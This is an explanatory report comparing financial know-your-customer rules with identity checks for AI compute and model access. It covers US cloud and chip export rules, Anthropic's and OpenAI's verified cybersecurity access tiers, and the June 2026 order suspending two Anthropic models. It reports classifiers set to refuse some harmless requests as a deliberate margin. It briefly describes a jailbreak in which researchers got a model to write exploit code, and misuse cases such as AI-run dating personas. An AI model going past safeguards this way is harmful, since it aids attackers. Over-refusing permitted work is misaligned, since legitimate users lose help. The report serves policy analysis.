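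It also covered only foreign customers, which suits a rule about foreign hackers better than one about dangerous AI, because it would not have covered an American who trained a dangerous model. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommended that providers also record and verify domestic customers whose compute use reached the frontier. Even a rule limited to foreigners affects Americans, however, because a provider has to ask every customer for some information to tell which ones are foreign. Remittance firms have a similar problem when they have to add up the transactions of people they were not required to identify.

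### The objections, and what became of the rule

i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the proposal had "fatal flaws". Its first complaint was about scope. It argued that the definition of IaaS was so vague that it could cover virtually any online service into which users enter information.

That reading seems far-fetched, because the 2021 order had defined IaaS as computing resources on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", which would exclude an ordinary web form. But the proposal was also meant to cover services that speed up websites or look up their addresses, and few people would describe these as renting a server. A company that sold them had good reason to ask whether it would have to collect identity documents.

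i2Coalition also complained that Commerce had offered no substantial evidence that the rule would work, which is harder to answer. A hacker who already pays with stolen cards can probably obtain a scan of a stolen passport as well. The checks would make this more expensive and leave investigators with more to follow up, but nobody had measured how much difference that would make.

Commerce had said that it used the comments from 2021 to bring its definitions closer to the industry's understanding, but i2Coalition was evidently not persuaded. Agencies normally reply to comments when they publish a final rule, but Commerce does not appear to have published one or formally withdrawn the proposal. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left the 2021 order in place.

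Two House members have also acted as though no such rule exists. In June 2026, they introduced a Cloud Security Act that would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said the bill would give companies the "legal clarity" to report bad actors. Companies would need that clarity much less if the 2024 proposal had already required them to report.

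### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

The government has since made more progress by regulating the chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licence requirements for advanced chips according to a country's tier. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

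With the May announcement, the bureau published a list of warning signs for companies that sell or host advanced chips, such as a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. This list is the closest equivalent in export control to a remittance firm's list of suspicious behaviour. The bureau also told cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer from China or another restricted country would use their chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

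In January 2026, know-your-customer checks became a condition of selling certain chips to China. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had normally refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exporters who meet a list of conditions. One condition is that the exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures and pass it to the bureau. These procedures are supposed to stop military users, weapons programmes and other prohibited parties from using the chips over the internet.

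If the buyer intends to rent out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are, or whose ultimate parent company is, located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter must verify that the buyer will not give prohibited parties remote access to models trained on the chips. The buyer also may not pass on the weights of those models (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees.

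Much of this depends on the honesty of the Chinese data centre. It knows who its users are and has a commercial interest in keeping them, while the exporter mostly passes on what it is told. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the information by any methods it considers appropriate. It also expected 100 more licence applications a year to add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes each, which is too little time to investigate remote users in much depth.

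### The November 2026 rule on remote access

These conditions still left a large gap outside China. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips even in another country, and the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the same company could rent time on someone else's chips in, say, Malaysia. The bureau had issued an opinion in 2009, and repeated it in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export control, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

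On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect before the public could comment on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies from such countries must now identify their end users.

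"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A remittance firm must add up a customer's cash across its branches for much the same reason. But as with remittances, a customer who rents a smaller amount from each of several unrelated operators would seem to stay below the limit.

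Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and now wants to rent 2,000 H200s to a Chinese AI company. It needs a licence for the change. If it was already serving the Chinese company before the rule appeared, it has 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

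The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption is understandable because these systems pose little military risk, but it may be hard to enforce. A provider can probably tell that a customer is training a large model, but may not be able to tell a recommender from a language model without looking at the code or data. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change such details.

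### The bills in Congress

The rule addresses remote access indirectly, by controlling the export or transfer of chips. It is aimed at foreign data centres and does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

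The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Tang reported that senators were working on tougher proposals of their own. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. The November rule makes the bill less urgent, but a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

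### Prohibited parties and degrees of risk

In export-control screening, suppliers mostly check whether a customer is prohibited. This means finding out whether the company is on the Entity List, whether its ultimate parent is in China, and whether the end user is military. If any of these is true, the supplier needs a licence or must refuse the sale. If none is true and nothing looks suspicious, the sale can go ahead.

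The FATF's risk-based approach mainly affects how closely a firm checks each customer, and it prohibits almost nobody. Money service businesses also have to check customers against sanctions lists, and a sender on one of those lists can't send any money.

Some export rules involve degrees of risk, but the government assesses that risk. The bureau reviews certain licence applications case by case, and it singled out the five countries because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A remittance firm must sort its customers by risk and vary its checks accordingly, but a cloud provider does not have to. The 2024 proposal, with its risk-based identification programme, would have come closer to that requirement.

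The difference matters most for customers who have no connection with a restricted country. A criminal in Ohio who wants to train a model for cyberattacks would pass export screening, because they are not on any list and have no Chinese parent company. Egan and Heim's scheme would identify such a person, but only if they used as much compute as a leading AI developer. Export screening may stop a Chinese company with a harmless project, unless it gets a licence. That is reasonable if the aim is to limit China's access to computing power, as it is in the bureau's recent rules, but the screening does little to prevent misuse by anyone else.

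### Rules outside the United States

Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt similar checks, and eventually an international body like the FATF to align them, because customers could otherwise move to providers in places with looser rules. In 2023 they reviewed how the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia were approaching AI regulation, and described no comparable duty on cloud companies in any of them. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its duties for the most powerful models on their developers and doesn't require cloud providers to identify their customers.

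India has gone further, though for cybersecurity rather than AI. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, to record their customers' validated names and addresses. They must also record each customer's ownership and reason for using the service, and keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order has no compute threshold and covers Indian as well as foreign customers. Several large VPN companies, whose customers pay them for privacy, removed their servers from India rather than comply.

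## How do AI companies verify the people who use their models?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, reserve their strictest identity checks for people who want help that the models normally refuse to give, mostly with hacking or biology. Users who pass get fewer refusals and sometimes a more capable model. The companies designed these programmes and can change them at any time. But in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using two models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

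### Why a developer wants to know who is asking

A security team and a criminal may make the same request, so a developer that doesn't know who is asking has to help both or refuse both.

Anthropic often refuses harmless requests along with harmful ones. It runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin wider than ever for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, and expected the extra refusals to frustrate people.

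If Anthropic knows that a user is a professional tester, it can relax the classifiers for that user and leave them in place for everyone else. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* makes a similar case for checking biologists, because knowing more about applicants helps OpenAI tell "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people who have no scientific need for the help.

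The companies worry most about people who can prompt a model directly. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer a model towards harm, while someone who receives only a finished software patch has much less opportunity to do so.

These checks assume that a person's identity is a good guide to their intentions. It often is, but a tester with perfect credentials can still turn to crime, and a thief can take over an honest tester's account. Both companies have many rules about how verified users sign in because of the risk of theft.

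### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic asks for identification only in some cases. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may see a request when trying to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check users' identities. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. The document must be a physical original with a photograph, and it must be in date, legible and undamaged. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, student cards, temporary paper documents or digital driving licences. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on its behalf shows their own identity document.

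Persona holds the pictures. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them, train models on them or share them for marketing, though its staff can view them in Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. This may reassure people who don't want their passport stored with their private conversations, but Anthropic still knows whose account it is.

A successful identity check shows that a real person is present and matches the document, but not whether that person knows how to test a bank's defences or has the bank's permission. Anthropic therefore asks security professionals for more information.

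### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is for people whose work Claude would otherwise block, such as those who need to exploit a flaw to prove it is real. Users on the free plan aren't eligible. People don't need special access to use Claude to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts.

Until October 2026, the programme had a single tier of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include recent versions of Claude Mythos. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable but has fewer safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos to only a small group of organisations, but since October a freelance researcher who passes the checks has been able to use a recent version.

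| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Attacking systems with permission to test them, writing attack code | Testing critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
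| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their security work. Organisations must also declare that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, and that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is the password a customer's software uses to reach the model, so a thief who stole one could pass as the customer. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys at this tier and will require authentication that resists phishing.

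Red Team Access takes its name from the "red teams" that attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. The evidence required depends on the kind of applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, which could be a professional accreditation, full membership of an international forum of security teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A company's in-house team has to document the company's security programme, name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of skill, such as certificates or a redacted test report. Government teams face similar requirements.

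A small firm without such a credential can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. A firm that registers in March and applies in December is three months too early for this route, but it may qualify at once if CVE credits it with finding a flaw. Otherwise it can use Defense Access while it waits, and it will need a separate approval before it uses the programme on clients' systems.

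Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Some requirements are harder to check. For instance, applicants "attest" to their own security controls, and Anthropic presumably doesn't see the written permission for every test an approved team carries out.

The user caps limit how many people one approval can cover. Only members of the team named in the application may use the two higher tiers. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator also counts towards the cap. If an organisation exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose access until it removes somebody.

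The US government is involved only in Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". The applicant must show that it is authorized to test systems of this importance and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, so running a power grid is not enough to qualify. If a Brazilian firm that tests Brazil's grid applied, American officials would presumably be involved in the decision, and the firm might not welcome that.

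### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI calls its cybersecurity products Daybreak and offers verified users two levels of access, Blue and Red. In security, blue teams defend systems and red teams attack them. Blue is for tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works, while Red is for advanced security tests and research into new flaws.

Approval for Blue makes less difference with OpenAI's newest models than with its older ones.

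| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
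| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A freelance researcher with Blue can therefore use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, but it will refuse their requests as often as anyone else's. To get fewer refusals, the researcher has to use a weaker model. OpenAI is working on reducing refusals on GPT-6 Astra for Blue users. Anthropic's policy is more generous to individuals, at least as written, because Defense Access includes Mythos.

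Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and secure their account with a hardware key, a small device used to sign in. The secret inside the key must be impossible to copy, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI must also be able to confirm the key's model, and it currently rejects two models made by TrustKey. People who already had individual access had until 1 October 2026 to meet these rules. Anyone who turns off the security settings or no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again.

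Organisations go through a separate process, and these hardware-key rules don't apply to them. An administrator applies on the organisation's behalf, and OpenAI may ask about the organisation's expertise, its planned work and the accounts it will use. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Once OpenAI approves an organisation, its administrators choose which staff or projects get access. Even then, reduced refusals stay off until somebody enables them for a request.

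OpenAI has also verified organisations for reasons unrelated to hacking. In April 2025, it began asking for a government identity document from organisations that wanted to use certain models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to open several verified accounts.

### Checks on biologists

In June 2026, OpenAI's trusted access for biology was open to organisations but not to individuals. It covered OpenAI's general-purpose models. Organisations had to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI describes as one of its most capable models for biology.

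Applicants must prove their identity, their connection to the organisation and their authority to act for it. The proposed research must also fit the organisation's mission. A hospital that wants help with a vaccine would have little trouble meeting this requirement, but an advertising agency would need a strong justification for the same request.

The organisation must also promise to have a way to report misconduct, controls against insiders who abuse their position, and a named person who oversees how staff use the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. A false statement in the application is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund.

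OpenAI therefore relies on the organisation to watch its own researchers. A university probably knows its laboratory staff better than OpenAI does. But an organisation set up to deceive OpenAI could make the same promises.

### What stays prohibited for everyone

Verified users still face limits. In every tier of its cyber programme, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. For example, a tester with Specialized Access may look for a way into a power grid's control system but may not use that access to cut the power.

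OpenAI's main condition is that Daybreak users test only systems they own or have explicit authority to test. It also forbids otherwise legitimate techniques if someone uses them maliciously or goes beyond what the system's owner agreed to. These rules are sensible, but the model usually can't confirm who owns the system a user wants to test.

Approval also covers only one subject, so a red team with Anthropic's highest level of cyber access gets the same answers about dangerous biological viruses as any other customer. Both companies warn that, even for approved users, their safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work.

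### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreigner, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

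Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers, American and foreign. Amazon's cloud business, which also offered them, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### Anthropic's account and the government's

The company and the government explained the danger differently. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the administration also worried that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards with cleverly worded requests.

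Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said that the letter had not given specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said the demonstration the company had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, AI companies could hardly release any new ones.

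Anthropic later said the jailbreak came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He acknowledged that the order had not gone through a review by several government departments,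 and said it didn't need one.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a jailbreak would be more worrying if a foreign intelligence service was using it. The accounts differ on how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do, and Anthropic has given more specific evidence on this point. It named the weaker models that could do the same thing, a claim other researchers can check. It also said that researchers at the same Commerce Department centre had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But this is Anthropic's description of their opinion, and the company had an interest in getting its product back on sale.

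### How the models came back

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic.

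On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and fix security risks, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to important new models so they could test them before release.

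Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced honest users too.

Anthropic's published commitments did not include finding out its users' nationality. If the government repeated the order, the company might well have to turn off the model for everyone again.

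### Could Anthropic have blocked only foreigners?

Anthropic said that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A company can usually estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but that would not have helped much because the order depended on nationality, so it covered a Canadian in Chicago but not an American in Paris.

Identity documents would have helped only partly. Anthropic's own checks accept driving licences, which usually don't prove citizenship. A passport does, but American export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so someone with an Indian passport may not count as foreign. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents too. It could not have collected and checked them in 90 minutes for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

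People who use a model through a business are even harder to verify. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people also reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools, sales software or autonomous AI agents. If an American bank builds a programming assistant on Fable and a French employee in its New York office uses it, Anthropic sees a request from the bank but doesn't know that the employee is French, though the bank's personnel department probably does.

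The exemption of 26 June avoided this problem, because the government approved organisations and let all their staff use Mythos, whatever their nationality. Officials could look into about 100 well-known institutions within two weeks, but they could not have done the same for millions of individuals.

If Anthropic had recorded every user's citizenship in advance, it might have kept the models running for Americans. But it would have had to ask hundreds of millions of people for sensitive documents to prepare for a kind of order the government had never issued. Foreign customers would still have lost access, perhaps with less chance of regaining it quickly, because American customers would have had less reason to complain.

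The check would also have given little protection against the danger Lutnick described, because a foreign intelligence service can pay an American to open an account or set up a company in Delaware. An order against all foreigners would mostly have stopped ordinary users, such as programmers in Toronto, because its intended targets had the most skill and money to get around it.

### Who is kept out, and who has to wait

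Individuals are the largest group without access to the higher tiers. Neither Red Team Access nor Daybreak Red accepts applications from individuals, although OpenAI says that some may get Daybreak Red as an exception. The drawback is that this limits access for independent researchers, who find many software flaws. The companies may reasonably think that an organisation has more to lose than an individual if it breaks the rules, and that its managers can supervise its staff.

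Others can't pass the first check. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI rejects anyone whose documents show that they are under 18. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper driving licences, which may be all that someone has during a renewal. Nor does it accept digital licences, even though the FATF now says that good digital identity systems can make remote business safer. For an individual Daybreak user, the obstacle may be having to buy a hardware key.

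Some qualified applicants have to wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. A defender responding to an attack can't wait that long. To reduce the harm from delays, Anthropic grants applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application. Applicants who don't qualify for any tier can still use the ordinary models, with their usual refusals.

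### Appeals and mistakes

Anthropic lets people try the identity check several times, and says better lighting or a different document fixes most failures. After that, they can ask its staff to review the case. Users who think Anthropic has wrongly banned their account can appeal to its Safeguards team through a form. An organisation that doesn't get into the cyber programme can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

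OpenAI gives individuals less opportunity to contest a decision. They may get another attempt at verification, but if their account remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for fraudsters to learn how to pass them, but it also makes it difficult for honest applicants to correct a mistake, because they don't know what it was.

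OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts it had affected. "This was our error," it wrote, and apologised for the disruption. OpenAI's wording suggests that the process had approved people without checking them properly, though some of them were probably legitimate researchers who had done everything OpenAI asked. They had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

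OpenAI's account-security rules can also lock out an account's owner. Someone who loses their hardware key can sign in with another registered key, or use a recovery code and wait 48 hours. If they lose all of these, they may never get back into the account, because support staff can't bypass the protection. A bank customer who loses a card can normally get a new one by proving who they are. OpenAI's rule is harsher, but it prevents a thief from getting into an account by persuading support staff to make an exception.

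### Which parts the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the tiers, evidence, user caps and hardware keys themselves, and apply them through customer contracts. Anthropic cites legal obligations as one reason for verifying identity but doesn't name a law. The United States was still leaving major AI developers to regulate themselves at the end of September 2026, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. American companies must not do business with people on US sanctions lists, but they largely decide for themselves how to check.

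The June order was compulsory while it lasted, though its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented for Commerce to treat access to a model as an export, which went against the department's earlier opinions on cloud computing. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objected that the order covered the models themselves, while users receive only the models' answers.

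The government can also influence who gets a model without issuing an order to its developer. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers show officials their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. On 26 June, the day Mythos returned to its approved users, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

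A congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

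## Which tiers and thresholds carry over from money to AI?

Stricter checks for riskier customers carry over to AI fairly well. Fixed thresholds carry over only for harms that require a large volume of use. Training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations, and copying someone else's takes an enormous number of queries. A company can count these much as a remittance firm counts dollars. But someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one good answer, so it makes more sense to base that check on what the model can do or how the customer behaves.

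### Due diligence levels and access tiers

The three levels of due diligence look a lot like the access tiers of the AI companies' security programmes.

| Financial level | What the customer provides | Nearest AI equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Basic details, which the firm may verify later | An ordinary account with standard refusals | The developer may never verify who the customer is |
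| Standard | An identity document and a purpose | Anthropic's Defense Access, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | The AI customer gets fewer refusals, while the remittance customer gets the ordinary service |
| Enhanced | Evidence of where the money came from | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access, OpenAI's Daybreak Red | The AI customer has to prove skill and authority, and gets more capability in return |

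A remittance firm applies enhanced due diligence to customers it is worried about, such as a foreign minister sending $200 to a cousin, but they then get the same transfer as anyone else. AI customers request stricter checks themselves because passing them gives access they would not otherwise have. For example, a penetration-testing firm, which companies pay to break into their systems, applies for Red Team Access to get a model that helps with attacks.

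The AI tiers are therefore more like a licence to buy explosives than a remittance firm's risk rating. Applicants have to show that they are competent and that somebody supervises them. For instance, Anthropic requires organisations that want Red Team Access to confirm that they do background checks and control the devices their staff use. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, whereas remittance firms don't assess whether a transfer benefits the public.

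People with bad intentions have little reason to apply for vetted access, so most of them probably stay on ordinary accounts, where the developer knows least about them. An AI developer can tolerate this to some extent because the ordinary model refuses dangerous requests, but a remittance firm could not leave its riskiest customers in its lowest tier. Failing a check also matters less to the AI customer, who keeps the ordinary model, while a sender who can't prove their identity may not be able to send the money at all.

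*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes the licensing idea further by proposing that access to the most capable systems depend on a person's legitimate need, their organisation's responsibility and safeguards, and the consequences of misuse. The provider would identify users, log what they do and be able to revoke their access. The paper also proposes a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Finance has no such ceiling, since a customer who provides enough documentation can send any sum.

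### What the four risk factors become

Remittance firms consider the customer, the countries involved, the product and the delivery channel, all of which have counterparts in AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which give some idea of how useful each factor would be.

Customer risk depends partly on who employs the user. In May 2026, Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but also to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated further partly because the work was due to take place at a military research institute.

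AI developers treat country risk more bluntly than remittance firms do. A transfer to a grey-listed country can usually go ahead, perhaps after more questions, but Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. AI customers can also lie about their location more easily. A remittance has to reach the recipient's country, but a user anywhere can receive a model's answer through a rented server in Virginia. For example, a bird flu researcher in an unsupported region reached Claude through an American server, using an auto-generated username from a privacy-focused email service.

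Product risk depends on what the model can do, and it matters more in AI than in finance. A weak model can't give expert help with a virus, however suspicious the customer is. Privacy settings also affect this risk. Some customers have "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers. This suits businesses with confidential data, but the platform that served the chikungunya researchers used it to hide what they were asking.

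The delivery channel may be the developer's own app, another company's product or a reseller. Anthropic traced one grant application, for research on the group of viruses that includes smallpox, to an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers. Checking the account holder's passport would have identified the reseller but not the person who wrote the application.

### Counting dollars and messages

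A developer could copy the American $3,000 rule almost directly by asking for identification once a customer had spent a certain sum or used a certain number of tokens, the fragments of words by which developers usually charge. Similarly, Nvidia's safety framework includes plans for know-your-customer screening "for users with high output needs", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

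For many dangerous AI requests, however, the amount a customer spends is a poor guide to the harm. A launderer with $1 million has to move all of it, even if he splits it into many transfers. A criminal who wants a working attack on a hospital's network might get it in one conversation that costs a few dollars. Checks triggered by spending would fall mostly on software companies, whose programs send requests all day.

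The number of requests also makes checking harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that providers checking people who train models deal with large, identifiable customers and long jobs, while those checking people who use models must handle a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by software.

Usage thresholds are more useful against misuse that needs volume. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, these personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the fraud was not visible in any single one. But the studio spread its traffic over many throwaway accounts, which would have made a per-account limit much less effective.

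### How long it takes to reach 10^26 operations

An amount threshold suits training better, because a large model takes a great deal of computing and the cloud provider already measures it for billing. The conversion is simple:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)

The speed is in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is below 100% because the chip spends some time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order on AI, takes about 69 million chip-hours.

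By 2026, customers could also rent Nvidia's B200, which is about 2.25 times as fast at the same numerical precision.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | 69 million | 31 million |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 13 days |
| Time on 20,000 chips | 145 days | 64 days |
| Rough rental price | $111 million | $168 million |

The prices come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which gives median posted prices in November 2026 of $1.60 an hour for chips from 2020 to 2023 and $5.45 for newer ones. The totals are rough because each group mixes several kinds of chip and anyone who rents 100,000 of them will negotiate.

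Prices also vary widely for the same chip. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists the H100 at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. At those prices, the same training run would cost from $96 million to $853 million, which is a good reason to set the threshold in operations instead of dollars.

Counting operations isn't exact either. A provider that can't see the customer's code has to estimate utilisation. If it assumes 40% and the actual figure is 20%, the customer has done half as much computing as the provider thinks. Chips also run about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic, which many developers now use for part of their training.

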